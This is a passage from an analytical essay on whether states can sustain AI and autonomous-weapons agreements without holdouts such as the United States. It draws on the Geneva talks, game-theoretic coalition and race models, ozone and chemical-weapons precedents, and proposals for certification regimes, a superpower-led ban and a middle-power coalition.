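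Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed talks on a binding treaty, to finish within a year. Around 100 states wanted binding rules. Mother Jones (2026) reports that the International Committee of the Red Cross had also asked for binding rules within a year, including a ban on using autonomous weapons against people. But the convention's parties decide by consensus, so a single state can block a decision. The United States, Russia and Israel opposed binding rules, according to The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026).

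Russia did the most to slow the meeting. Diplomats said its objections to the rules of procedure forced the cancellation of several formal sessions early in the week. The News International attributes the compromise to a final night of talks, and Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026) cites the Guardian as reporting that the session ended just before 5 a.m. on Saturday 21 November. Geo News' *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026) quotes one diplomat as saying that the military powers had managed to "impose many obstacles".

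The dispute was over the verb in the mandate. Julien Thöni, the conference's Swiss president, told reporters that some delegations objected to a mandate to "negotiate". Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports that the parties agreed to "develop" an agreement instead, while other reports give the word as "elaborate". The parties have until 2028, have not promised that the result will be binding, and will again work by consensus.

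The seven still made some progress. Since 2023 the parties had asked experts only to draft elements of a possible agreement, but now they have asked for the agreement itself. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement", while admitting that the glass could look half empty, according to CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). António Guterres had wanted negotiations on binding rules to begin by the end of 2026. The Guardian noted that the convention's parties had agreed no new weapons law in 30 years. They did add a protocol in 2003, but it deals with clearing unexploded munitions after a war.

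Delay favours the states that are building these weapons. According to Mother Jones, many drones in Ukraine already use AI to steer themselves over the last 500 metres to a target. By 2028 more armies will depend on such systems, and a ban would require them to give up more than it would now.

Nobody can say exactly how much each opponent contributed. Mint's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* (2026) reports that campaign groups mainly blamed Russia. Mother Jones and The News International name Israel as an opponent but describe no separate action by it. This uncertainty is normal under the consensus rule, because once Russia had objected, a government that disliked the proposal just as much could keep quiet and let Moscow take the criticism.

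A state that opposes a text under a consensus rule isn't necessarily a spoiler. The parties accepted that rule when they joined, and it exists to keep major military powers in the negotiations. A protocol that bound only countries without autonomous weapons would protect few people. Russia and the United States have long argued that existing laws of war govern these weapons, and they are entitled to vote for that view. Cancelling meetings over procedure is harder to defend, since it took away time the others had set aside to bargain. However, all three could have blocked the final mandate and did not, which suggests that they preferred a weak process inside the convention to a stronger treaty made elsewhere.

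### American, Chinese and Russian conduct on AI

Outside Geneva, little of what the three powers have done meets all the conditions.

| Conduct | Does it hinder other states' agreement? | Is it directed at the agreement? | Assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| The United States refused to sign in Paris and A Coruña | Only indirectly | No | Bystander |
| The United States and Russia opposed binding rules in Geneva | Yes, because of the consensus rule | Yes | Spoiler to its supporters, hard bargaining to others |
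| Russia raised procedural objections in Geneva | Yes | Probably | Closest to a spoiler |
| China founded the World AI Cooperation Organization | Not so far | Unclear | Possible rival forum |
| American and Chinese companies race to build frontier AI | Yes, by making restraint expensive | No | Not a spoiler, but a similar effect |

The United States would point out in its defence that it has refused openly. It voted against texts it disliked at the UN, lost, and let the majority carry on. Tension with Washington may have put some countries off signing in A Coruña, but that is different from a campaign to stop them. No AI equivalent of the non-surrender agreements is publicly known. If Washington tied military aid or access to chips to a promise not to join the Nordic call, or sanctioned the staff of an AI safety body, it would be treating an AI accord as it treated the court.

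The New Delhi Declaration is harder to classify, because nobody outside the talks can tell whether American diplomats demanded the softer wording or the Indian hosts offered it. A government that joins on its own terms is not necessarily a spoiler, but if it regularly refuses to sign unless specific duties are removed, the other members end up with weaker rules than they would have agreed to without it.

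China can say that it has supported the UN's work on AI throughout, and that its new organisation in Shanghai is open to other countries. The organisation does not regulate developers, so its members can still join a stricter accord. It would become a rival forum if its members adopted looser safety standards and presented them as a substitute for a treaty negotiated elsewhere. China might in turn call Pax Silica, the American supply-chain grouping, a rival forum, although that group covers trade in chips and materials rather than rules for AI.

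China's preference for consensus deserves more suspicion. If Beijing praised the process while using the consensus rule to block any limit on its own companies, that would look like spoiling from the inside, although many smaller states like the rule for reasons unrelated to China. In 2018 China said it supported a ban on using autonomous weapons but not on developing them, which would allow an army to build them and keep them for later.

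Russia has the weakest defence against being called a spoiler on military AI. Its officials deny that any new restrictions are needed, so it is hard to imagine a change to the text that would satisfy them. On civilian AI, Russia and the states that voted against its November resolution could each call the other a spoiler of the UN's work, which illustrates Newman and Richmond's objection.

The race between American and Chinese companies to build more capable models could do more damage than any of these manoeuvres. But it began before there was an accord to undermine, and both countries would continue it even if there were no AI declarations. Washington would also argue that its lead offers protection and that giving it up would give China an advantage. Members of an AI treaty might still abandon their own limits to keep up, much as Russia's neighbours went back to landmines.

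An absent state's motives are hard to read, but other states can learn something about them by meeting a specific objection and watching how the state responds. A limited spoiler should then stop obstructing, as the United States did over Darfur, while a greedy one will ask for something else. The New Delhi declaration was only a partial test because it required so little. A clearer test would be an accord under which national authorities carry out independent safety tests, with no international agency. This would meet the stated American objection to global governance, so if Washington still worked to stop other countries from adopting it, that objection could not be the whole reason for its opposition.

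## How many states can hold an agreement without the holdout?

If the United States stayed out of an AI accord but did nothing to obstruct it, the other governments would still have to find it worthwhile to keep their promises while American companies carried on as before. Economists have studied this problem mainly for environmental agreements. In *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, Barrett (1994) reasoned that because no third party can enforce such agreements, each member must do better by staying in than by leaving. He concluded that they achieve little when many countries share the resource.

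*Formation of international environmental agreements and payoff allocation* (2026) sets out the usual two-part test of stability. An agreement is internally stable if no member would gain by leaving, and externally stable if no outsider would gain by joining.

### Ten identical states

Suppose ten identical states can each restrain their AI developers or leave them alone. A state that restrains its developers loses 3.5, in arbitrary units, through lower income or less military advantage. Every state, including that one, gains 1 because the world becomes a little safer. A state acting alone would lose 3.5 to gain 1, so none acts, and all ten get 0. If all ten restrained their developers, each would gain 10 and lose 3.5, for a net gain of 6.5.

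Suppose some of them form an accord whose members restrain their developers only if the group gains by it. With three members, each would gain 3 and lose 3.5 from restraint, so they would not restrain their developers. With four, each would come out 0.5 ahead.

| States that restrain developers | Each member gets | Each outsider gets |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.5 | 4 |
| 5 | 1.5 | 5 |
| 9 | 5.5 | 9 |
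| 10 | 6.5 | No outsiders |

Four is the only size at which the accord both has an effect and lasts. If one of the four left, the other three would abandon the accord, and the payoff of the state that left would drop from 0.5 to 0. A fifth state has no reason to join, because it would get 1.5 inside and gets 4 outside. Larger groups fall apart for the same reason. A member of a group of five could raise its payoff from 1.5 to 4 by leaving, because the other four would carry on.

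With ten identical states, the stable group has four members. The other six free-ride, and each gains eight times as much as a member. The accord achieves a total gain of 26 out of a possible 65, or 40 per cent. With a hundred identical states, the stable group would still have four members, and it would achieve about 4 per cent of the possible gain.

In this example, four states can hold an accord without the holdout, whichever state that is. But the accord cannot grow, because each new member makes staying outside more attractive.

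A penalty on outsiders can change that. A state that stays out saves 3.5 but loses the benefit of 1 from its own restraint, for a net gain of 2.5. If the penalty is above 2.5, every outsider does better to join, so full membership becomes stable and no state incurs the penalty.

But the size of the penalty may depend on how many members impose it. Suppose each member's trade restrictions reduce an outsider's payoff by 0.3. Nine members could then impose a penalty of 2.7, enough to keep the tenth state in. Four could impose only 1.2, which is too little to attract a fifth, so an accord that would be stable with ten members could never grow to ten from four. To attract a fifth state, each of the four would have to impose more than 0.625.

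The members must also be willing to carry out the threat of trade restrictions. If one state leaves the group of ten, the other nine still get 5.5 each, or less if the restrictions hurt their own businesses. They would then be tempted to let the state go unpunished, and a government that expected this would ignore the threat. Barrett (2008), in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, argued that a climate treaty has to enforce participation as well as compliance, but warned that strong trade restrictions may lack credibility and legitimacy.

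### When one developer can cause the whole harm

The arithmetic changes if a single unrestrained developer can cause the whole harm. Suppose restraint still reduces each member's payoff by 3.5, but every state gains 10 if all ten take part and nothing if even one does not. Full membership still leaves each state 6.5 better off, but with only nine members, each member is 3.5 worse off.

Free-riding disappears because a state that leaves a complete accord loses 6.5 and gains nothing. But joining benefits a state only if all the others join too, so both full membership and no membership are stable. A state should join if it thinks there is more than a 35 per cent chance that all nine others will. If it judges each of them separately, it needs to be about 89 per cent sure of each, because nine independent chances of 89 per cent multiply to about 35 per cent. If only one other state mattered,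 35 per cent confidence in it would be enough.

How closely AI resembles either version depends on how likely each unrestrained developer is to cause a catastrophe. Suppose each of the ten states has one developer, and each developer, if unrestrained, has an independent 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe. With no accord, the chance of at least one catastrophe is about 65 per cent. An accord among nine states cuts it to 10 per cent, so the members gain a great deal without the holdout. If each developer had a 90 per cent chance, the same accord would cut the risk only from near certainty to 90 per cent.

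People who expect AI to do harm mainly through accidents, crime and faulty products should therefore find the first example more useful. Those who believe that anyone who builds superintelligence with present methods will lose control of it expect something close to the all-or-nothing example. Some measures, such as tests before a product goes on sale, need no accord because they protect a country's own users.

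Governments may also disagree about which example applies. Suppose one of the ten doubts the danger and values its prevention at 3 instead of 10. It will refuse to pay 3.5 even if it is certain the other nine will join, and in the all-or-nothing case the other nine then get no benefit. Better information about the danger might persuade that government, but a penalty for staying out or a payment for joining would also be enough if it exceeded 0.5.

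### One state much larger than the rest

The ten identical states in the first example represent AI poorly, because most of the companies that build the leading models are in the United States or China. A more realistic example adds an eleventh state where much of the development takes place. Its restraint therefore gives every state, including itself, a benefit of 5, but also gives it a loss of 12 from giving up a profitable lead.

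The large state will not act alone, since it would give up 12 for a benefit of 5. Four of the others can still hold their small accord and get 0.5 each, while the large state gets 4 without doing anything. If all eleven restrained their developers, the ordinary states would each get 11.5, but the large state would get only 3, so it does better staying out while four others act.

The other ten states could pay the large state to join. If each gave it 1, it would get 13, more than the 10 it would get by staying outside while they all restrained their developers. The ten would each get 10.5, compared with 6.5 if the large state stayed out. Alternatively, they could penalise it for staying out, but the penalty would have to be above 7, nearly three times the 2.5 threshold for an ordinary state, and a state with a large economy is usually harder to hurt.

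A large holdout can also raise the cost of restraint for everyone else. If its companies took the customers that members' companies turned away, the cost to each member might rise from 3.5 to 5.5, and the accord would need six members instead of four for them to gain. If the cost rose to 10, even an accord of all ten ordinary states would only break even. An accord can survive a holdout at first and fail later, as the holdout's lead grows and members find their own limits harder to justify.

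In the all-or-nothing case, the number of signatories hardly matters. If only the United States and China had developers capable of causing the harm, both would have to agree, and limits on developers elsewhere would add nothing until other countries caught up. Other states would matter mainly for what they could offer or threaten.

### Climate clubs

In *Climate Clubs*, Nordhaus (2015) tested penalties using estimates of real countries' costs and trade. Members of his club agree on a minimum price for carbon dioxide emissions and charge the same percentage tariff on all imports from non-members. Nordhaus divided the world into 15 regions and used a computer to search for groups that no set of regions would want to leave or join. He ran the search for four carbon prices and for tariffs from 0 to 10 per cent, 44 combinations in all.

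Without a tariff, no region joined at any of the four prices. At $25 a tonne, a tariff of 2 per cent or more brought every region in. At $50, a 5 per cent tariff achieved more than 90 per cent of the possible gain. At $100, even a 10 per cent tariff left some regions out, and at medium tariffs so many stayed out that the world's average carbon price was lower than under the $50 target.

Nordhaus estimated how the tariff would affect the United States. He assumed that the carbon price was $25 and that the other high-income countries had already joined. Without a tariff, the United States would be $8.2 billion a year better off outside, because it would avoid most of the cost of cutting emissions and still benefit from other countries' cuts. With a 4 per cent tariff, it would be $44.1 billion better off inside. Most of that change comes from the tariffs it would impose on the remaining outsiders,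 which would add an estimated $36.7 billion to its income. Across the 40 combinations with a tariff, the United States joined in 70 per cent, China in 63 per cent and India in 53 per cent.

In Nordhaus's model, members need no encouragement to carry out their tariff threats, because a small tariff benefits them by improving the terms on which they trade. But he assumed that non-members would not retaliate and that governments would rewrite trade law to prohibit retaliation. The United States or China would very likely retaliate, and a tariff war would remove the benefit. Nordhaus also warned of dangers to the open trading system.

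He also simulated the Kyoto Protocol, starting with its original members and no penalties, and the group collapsed every time. The real protocol did better, even allowing for its easier targets. The survival of the EU's carbon market suggests that governments also keep promises for reasons the model leaves out, such as domestic law and voters who care about the climate.

The gains from AI may be too large for a modest tariff to matter. Nordhaus estimated that a 2 per cent tariff by all other regions would cost the United States about $10 billion a year at 2011 prices. A government that expected to gain far more than that from leading in AI would accept the tariff. His model also has no catastrophic threshold. He noted that if emissions above a certain level caused unlimited damage, different groups of countries could keep the world below it, and their agreement might survive one country's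 departure but not several countries changing sides. If a single developer could cause an AI catastrophe, an accord to prevent it would fail if even one country left.

### Depth and breadth

Nordhaus's $100 price failed because the penalty attached to it was too weak for so high a price. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?*, made this argument more generally. They defined the depth of a treaty as how far it requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. The deeper the treaty, the more a state gains by breaking it, and the harsher the punishment needed to deter violations.

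In their example, two countries each begin with tariffs of 100 per cent and agree to reduce them. If one cheats, the other goes back to high tariffs for a time. Two periods of punishment can sustain a tariff cut of 5 per cent, and even permanent punishment can sustain a cut of only about 37 per cent. A deeper agreement among the ten identical states would also need a harsher penalty. If a stricter AI accord doubled the benefit of each state's restraint to 2 and tripled the cost to 10.5, full membership would be worth 9.5 to each state instead of 6.5, but the penalty needed to keep everyone in would rise from 2.5 to 8.5.

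Good compliance records can be misleading, because the treaties may require little. Downs and his colleagues compared this to a school orchestra that makes few mistakes because it plays only easy pieces. For example, the SALT II agreement, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1979, limited launchers but allowed the number of nuclear weapons to grow by 50 to 70 per cent. The New Delhi Declaration requires even less, since its nearly 90 signatories can keep their voluntary promises without changing much.

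It seems to follow that an accord cannot both be deep and have many members. Downs and his colleagues raised this possibility in 1996, but on whether the trade-off was real they wrote, "We do not know." In *Managing the Evolution of Multilateralism* (1998), Downs, Rocke and Barsoom argued that founders could reduce the trade-off by admitting states in sequence according to their preferences, and tested the idea on the European Union and twenty environmental agreements.

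Other research is more mixed. Gilligan (2004) points out that the postwar trade agreement, the GATT, admitted some very protectionist countries, including India, and that the founders of the International Monetary Fund hoped for as many members as possible. Neither set of founders seems to have followed the advice to begin with the most committed states. *A Deepening/Widening Tradeoff?*, a study of the GATT and the World Trade Organization, suggests that the trade-off might appear later, as an organisation grows and its members find it harder to agree on anything new. It focuses on the two bodies' practice of deciding by consensus, which UN negotiators on AI may also adopt.

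Bernauer, Kalbhenn and colleagues (2017), in *Is There a 'Depth Versus Participation' Dilemma in International Cooperation?*, examined separately the features that make an agreement deep. Specific obligations reduced participation, but monitoring and enforcement did not. Agreements tended to attract more members if they included dispute settlement, and substantially more if they offered assistance. Negotiators may have written strong enforcement only where they already expected states to accept it, so the result doesn't prove that enforcement is harmless. Still, it suggests that the founders of an AI accord could include inspections without losing many members if they offered something in return. Poorer countries might want technical help or money to take part, and Zambia said the UN's Global Dialogue on AI lacked such support.

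Money and technical help would attract Washington much less, and the Trump administration has said it objects to international authority, which inspections might require. If founders admitted states in order of enthusiasm, the United States would be close to last. By then the others might have agreed on strict rules, which would make the accord more valuable to them but harder for the United States to join.

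### Requiring the holdout to join

Another way to deal with free-riding is a minimum-participation clause, under which a treaty takes effect only when enough states, or certain named states, have joined. If the ten identical states agree that the treaty binds no one until all ten have ratified it, a state that refuses can no longer benefit from the others' restraint. It gets 0 instead of 9, so it does better to join and get 6.5.

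A clause that cancels the accord unless all ten states join is hard to believe. If one state refuses, the other nine can each get 5.5 by dropping the clause and going ahead, or nothing by sticking to it, and the holdout can guess which they will choose. In the all-or-nothing case, where the accord works only if every state joins, the clause is believable because nine states have no reason to go ahead alone. It also protects states that join early, since they don't have to comply until every state has joined. Such a clause is therefore most useful for AI dangers where one missing state ruins the accord.

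Founders could set a lower threshold to avoid depending on every state. If the treaty needed nine of the ten, one state could stay out and collect 9 while the members got 5.5 each. States would compete to be the one outside. Once one had refused, each of the remaining nine could block the treaty. Russia and Japan gained this power over the Kyoto Protocol after the United States and Australia refused to join.

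A state whose membership is essential can demand payment for joining. If the founders could not change the clause, the nine would be better off paying the tenth up to 6.5 each than letting the treaty fail. If they could change it, they would pay no more than 1 each, because they could get 5.5 each without the tenth state. Easier amendment weakens the threat but also limits what a holdout can extract. No payment will win over a government that wants the treaty to fail, and the clause then lets one state stop everyone else, as it has with the nuclear test ban.

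A treaty could instead set different thresholds for different duties. Incident reporting, which is useful whoever takes part, might take effect after twenty ratifications, and a cap on training compute only after the United States and China ratify. The holdouts could then block only the part that would achieve little without them.

### Races between two developers

Coalition models treat restraint as a one-time choice, but governments and companies can watch each other and change course. Recent models of AI races include these reactions, usually between two competitors. In January 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said he thought he would favour a pause if every competitor paused too. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, asked why such a pause is hard to arrange.

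In their model, two firms develop a technology, and each step raises profits but might trigger a disaster that ends both firms' profits for good. A firm that stops cannot start again. Suppose another month of development would raise a firm's future profits by 2 per cent and carry a 3 per cent risk of disaster. If its rival has stopped, the firm should stop too. If the rival keeps going, stopping achieves much less, because the rival's work creates the danger anyway. So the firms need to coordinate, as in the all-or-nothing example. If the extra profit were 4 per cent and the risk stayed at 3 per cent, each firm would continue whatever the other did.

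When the firms can see each other perfectly, they stop once the risk outweighs the extra profit, because the firm that stops first knows that its rival will see this and stop as well. If news of a stop travels slowly enough, or if the firms doubt each other's rationality, both may race until disaster. Faster monitoring usually helps, but at moderate levels of trust it can tempt each firm to wait for proof that the other has stopped.

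A second model, in Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), lets firms pause and restart while safety research advances at a steady speed. Disaster becomes possible only when the leading firm's technology gets ahead of safety. The firms race when the risk is low. When it is high, the leader pauses until safety or its rival catches up, and the firm behind keeps going. At levels in between, either outcome can last. Faster safety research favours restraint, while secret development works against it because a firm can build a bigger lead before its rival notices.

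The authors think both models might also apply to the United States and China. If so, a government that doubts the danger would be right, by its own estimate, to race, whatever assurances it had about its rival. The models also count only each player's own lost profits, not harm to everyone else. A government that cared about its citizens' lives would have more reason to stop than a firm that cared only about profit.

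*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* treats an agreement between rivals as more stable the less the first side to break it would improve its chance of winning the race. *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (2026), which concerns companies racing towards artificial general intelligence, argues that violations are easier to see when there are few competitors, but that each deal is still costly to verify. Fudenberg and Koh's point about secret development suggests that having few competitors makes violations easier to see only in models that companies have released.

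Fudenberg and Koh cite a 2024 paper by Emery-Xu, Park and Trager on how incomplete information about rivals' differing capabilities affects investment in safety. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) suggests that people also respond to their position in a race. A state that joined an accord while behind might therefore face more pressure to cut corners on safety than the leader, even though most discussion of holdouts concerns the leader.

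These race models leave out coalitions of smaller states, and the coalition models above leave out the race, so neither kind covers whether twenty governments could change the course of a contest between Washington and Beijing. Both also treat a state as one player with fixed aims, which fits the United States poorly, since its presidents have reversed each other on the Paris Agreement.

Most coalition models also assume that members do what they promised. *Does the grand coalition form?* (2026) treats signatories as a single player and acknowledges that a member that cannot leave an agreement can still break it. In the example with ten identical states, a member of the group of four that openly left would get 0, because the other three would stop. If it stayed and cheated secretly, the other three would carry on and it would get 3, instead of the 0.5 it would get by complying. The four-state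 accord therefore lasts only if members can detect cheating. In the all-or-nothing case, a state that believed in the danger would gain nothing by cheating, so inspectors would mainly need to watch governments that had signed without believing in the danger.

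## What has brought holdouts in, and would it work for AI?

Governments can bring in a holdout by penalizing it for staying out or by offering it something for joining. The 1987 ozone treaty did both, and the 1993 ban on chemical weapons relied mainly on penalties. Both treaties brought in important states that had hesitated.

### Ozone: trade limits, time and money

Governments agreed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987 to cut the use of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs). CFCs, then common in refrigerators, aerosols and foams, destroy the ozone layer that shields the Earth from ultraviolet radiation. The protocol took effect in January 1989, after countries responsible for at least two thirds of world consumption had ratified it, including the United States. China and India stayed out. They used very little per head but expected to use far more as their people bought refrigerators, and they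 objected to paying for a problem that rich countries had caused.

The negotiators had planned for such states. Developing countries that used less than 0.3 kilograms per head could wait ten years before making cuts. Members also had to restrict trade with states outside the protocol. From 1990 they stopped buying CFCs from those states, and from 1993 they also stopped selling CFCs to them or buying their refrigerators and other listed products that contained CFCs. A state outside the protocol could escape these restrictions by showing that it kept to the limits anyway.

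Time and the trade threat did not persuade China or India to join. In London in June 1990, the Montreal Protocol's members created a Multilateral Fund to pay developing countries' extra costs of switching to other chemicals. The fund had $160 million for its first three years, rising to $240 million if more countries joined, an increase meant mainly for China and India. China joined in June 1991 and India in June 1992, about six months before the ban on selling CFCs to non-members began.

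The money probably decided the timing, since the threat of trade limits had been in the text since 1987 without bringing in either country. But the limits gave them a reason not to hold out for a better offer. South Korea is better evidence that the threat worked. It exported cars and refrigerators, took no money from the fund and joined in February 1992.

The threat was believable because carrying it out cost the members little. Their chemical companies were already developing substitutes and did not want to compete with cheap CFCs from outside. No government challenged the restrictions under world trade rules.

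By September 2009 every member of the United Nations had joined the Montreal Protocol, but some producers still cheated. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one CFC had been rising since about 2012, and they later traced much of the increase to eastern China. Emissions fell after the Chinese authorities cracked down. The scientists had detected the violation in air samples taken thousands of kilometres away. Nobody could detect a secret AI training run that way.

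The Montreal Protocol is also a limited precedent for an absent superpower. The United States and Europe, which made most of the world's CFCs, joined at the start, and the holdouts were poorer countries that wanted access to their markets and technology.

### Chemical weapons: a deadline for the Senate

The Chemical Weapons Convention is a better test, because the United States was the one that hesitated. It signed in January 1993, but in September 1996 the treaty's supporters in the Senate withdrew it from a vote they expected to lose. Jesse Helms, the chairman of the Foreign Relations Committee, argued that inspectors would not detect cheating and that the most dangerous governments would not join.

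The convention divides chemicals into three lists. Members may trade those on the first, such as nerve agents, only with one another and in tiny amounts. The second covers chemicals with some commercial uses, such as thiodiglycol, an ink ingredient that can be made into mustard gas. Members had to stop trading these with non-members three years after the convention took effect. For chemicals on the third list, which industry uses in bulk, a buyer in a non-member state must certify how it will use them.

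American negotiators had helped to write these rules, which now threatened American companies. In October 1996 Hungary became the 65th country to ratify, so the convention would take effect 180 days later, on 29 April 1997, with or without the United States. The Chemical Manufacturers Association, the industry's main lobby, warned that its members could lose up to $600 million a year in exports. It had also helped to design the inspections and wanted its members' foreign competitors to follow the same rules. If the Senate refused, the United States would have no seat on the Executive Council, and no Americans would serve as inspectors. On 24 April the Senate consented to ratification by 74 votes to 26.

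The trade limits were only part of the reason the United States joined the Chemical Weapons Convention. They were predicted to cost the chemical industry about 1 per cent of its exports. Congress had decided in 1985 to destroy most of the American stockpile, so joining meant giving up little more. The Senate had also negotiated 28 conditions, and Bob Dole, its former Republican leader, dropped his opposition the day before the vote. But the countdown to the treaty taking effect set a date after which delay would hurt a well-organised industry. American chemists had helped to defeat the Geneva Protocol in 1926, but seventy years later their industry lobbied for this stricter treaty.

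The same limits have not brought in Egypt, Israel or North Korea. Lost chemical sales matter little to a government that thinks its security depends on staying out.

### When the old situation is no longer available

The American political scientist Lloyd Gruber gave a less comfortable explanation of late joining in *Ruling the World* (2000). A state that joins an agreement voluntarily presumably gains by joining, but Gruber asked what that gain should be measured against. If a group of states can go ahead without another state and leave it worse off, that state can no longer keep things as they were. It may join because that is better than being left out, even though it would have preferred no agreement at all. Gruber called the group's advantage "go-it-alone power".

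Suppose a holdout's position is worth 10 before an accord exists. The others form one without it and send their trade elsewhere, so its position falls to 6 if it stays out and 8 if it joins. It joins because that leaves it 2 better off than staying out, but it is still 2 worse off than before the accord.

One of Gruber's cases is Mexico. After a free trade agreement between the United States and Canada took effect in 1989, Mexico risked losing investment to Canada. In 1990 it asked for its own agreement, which became the North American Free Trade Agreement. Another is Britain, which stayed out of the European exchange-rate mechanism when it began in 1979, joined in October 1990 and left in September 1992. A state that joins only because staying out has become worse has little commitment to the agreement.

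This explanation is hard to test because it depends on what leaders would have preferred in a situation that no longer existed. Mexico's president, Carlos Salinas, also wanted a treaty that would make his economic reforms harder to reverse, so he may have thought Mexico gained outright.

For AI, the important condition is that the group's cooperation must hurt outsiders. Restraint on AI helps them instead, because they enjoy a safer world and face fewer competitors. Trade restrictions can reverse that, but only if the group is large enough. In 2017 President Donald Trump withdrew the United States from the Trans-Pacific Partnership, a twelve-country trade agreement. The other eleven countries brought their own version into effect at the end of 2018, and the United States has not joined. Its economy was larger than theirs combined, so they could not make staying out very painful.

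### Certifying countries

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) sets out the most developed plan for using trade in this way. It proposes an International AI Organization that would certify countries, not companies or models. The organisation would set minimum standards and check whether each country's own regulator enforced them. A country might have to license the training of models above a compute threshold, the companies that train them, and data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips. Countries without a capable regulator could ask the organisation to monitor their companies.

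Certified countries would ban imports of goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified countries. They could also stop selling those countries specialised chips and other inputs. Trager and colleagues suggest making these bans a condition of certification, so a country that refused to impose them would itself be uncertified. Governments ordinarily hope that others will do the enforcing, but under this rule they could avoid it only by acting together. That would partly solve the problem that nine members are tempted to let a tenth leave unpunished.

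According to *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI*, by Trager, Kreps and Harack, the plan could start with "just a few major players". The stricter version would be harder to start, and if a key market left, others might follow. The plan depends on agreement about minimum standards and on most large markets adopting the bans. It does not cover military AI, and customs officers would find software harder to stop than goods.

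The organisation is modelled on three bodies, which deal with aviation, shipping and money laundering. The United States belongs to all three and is among their strongest enforcers. Its aviation regulator runs its own assessments of other countries' safety oversight. These bodies are therefore good evidence that certification can discipline small and middle-sized states, but little evidence of what would happen if the United States lacked a certificate.

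### A ban led by the superpowers

In November 2025, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American group that expects superintelligence built with present methods to kill everyone, published a draft treaty titled *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. The United States and China would govern the agreement together through an Executive Council, where each would have a veto. Members would ban training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> operations, which is less than developers used to train many existing models. They would also move into monitored facilities every cluster with more capacity than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which were worth about $500,000 in 2025.

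Article VI is the draft's main provision for states outside it. Members could normally sell AI chips to one another, but would normally refuse to sell chips or chipmaking machines to non-members. Even sales of the machines between members would need the Executive Council's approval, because a state might join, build factories and then leave. Outsiders could still rent monitored chips over the internet, although the drafters say members could end that too. A government would have to choose between supervised access to AI and very little new hardware.

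Article XII goes much further. Given credible evidence that any state, member or not, was trying to build superintelligence, members could restrict trade, impose visa bans and appeal to the UN Security Council. As a last resort, they could sabotage its computers, seize its chips or bomb its data centres. Other members would promise not to retaliate against such actions.

The draft bases this on the right of self-defence in the UN Charter. Most international lawyers accept force in self-defence only against an armed attack, or at most an imminent one, and it is very doubtful that a training run would count as either. Members could waive their own objections by treaty, but under the third-state rule they could not waive a non-member's right not to be attacked.

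All of this assumes that Washington and Beijing have already joined. The drafters say that any workable agreement needs both, and admit that the political will does not exist. They estimate that an American pause alone would gain about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. A Chinese–American agreement that the two did not enforce on others might last a couple of years before the next developer caught up. Article VI could be very effective against a third country, but it would have to work against the United States without the government that the drafters expected to lead it.

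### A coalition of middle powers

Another recent plan starts without either superpower. Middle powers, states with large economies but no prospect of winning an AI race, would sign a binding agreement to control exports of AI hardware and software, and would restrict imports of AI services from non-members. If an outsider crossed agreed limits on dangerous research, the members would respond together, first with tighter export controls, then targeted sanctions, then a broad embargo and finally complete economic isolation. In extreme cases, the plan would also let them claim a right of self-defence.

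The agreement would take effect once its members had at least 20 per cent of the world's economic output and 20 per cent of its people, so the first signatories would not have to confront a superpower alone. The EU, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Canada and Australia together produce roughly 30 per cent of world output but have only about 9 per cent of its people. The EU and India together would meet both requirements. Without India, the rich countries would need several other populous states, such as Indonesia, Nigeria and Brazil.

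The plan's supporters expect membership to become more attractive as the group grows, until one superpower joins and leaves the other isolated. This is Gruber's mechanism on a very large scale. Their main worry is that leaders who believed superintelligence was a few years away might accept enormous losses for a chance at permanent dominance, so the penalties would have to work before leaders came to believe that. They also accept that Washington could press the members one at a time. To prevent defections, they rely on heavy penalties and on governments being convinced that even a friendly superpower's victory would end their independence. Few governments have shown that conviction, and even those that joined the Nordic call have asked for much less.

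### Who could withhold the chips?

The middle powers look strong in the chip industry. According to the MIRI draft, the Dutch company ASML makes all the machines that print the finest circuits with extreme ultraviolet light. TSMC of Taiwan makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced processors, and two or three companies dominate the special memory that AI chips need. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Dissecting the “Pax” in Pax Silica and Manila’s Opportunity* reports that China has 60 per cent of the world's rare earths and a near-monopoly on refining them.

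| Input | Main suppliers | Relation to the American-led Pax Silica group |
|---|---|---|
| Machines for printing the finest circuits | ASML, Netherlands | Member |
| Advanced processors | TSMC, Taiwan | Guest at the founding |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix and Samsung, South Korea; Micron, United States | Both countries are members |
| Design of AI chips | Mostly Nvidia, United States | The United States leads the group |
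| Rare earths | China | Outside, and the group's main concern |

A coalition that included the Netherlands, Taiwan and South Korea could in principle stop most of the supply of new AI chips to American companies. But these countries also depend on the United States. ASML builds the light sources for its most advanced machines in San Diego, and chip designers everywhere rely on American software. The United States has used this position before. In 2018, after the Dutch government had licensed the sale of one of these machines to a Chinese customer, American officials began pressing it to stop the sale, and it let the licence lapse in 2019. Nobody has shown that the Dutch government could put similar pressure on the United States.

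TSMC also depends on American customers. Its accounts for 2024 attribute about 70 per cent of its revenue to customers in North America, so it would lose most of its income if it stopped selling to Americans. Stanford University's AI Index put private investment in AI that year at $109 billion in the United States, $9 billion in China and less than $5 billion in Britain. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that the United States had about three quarters of the computing power in known AI supercomputers.

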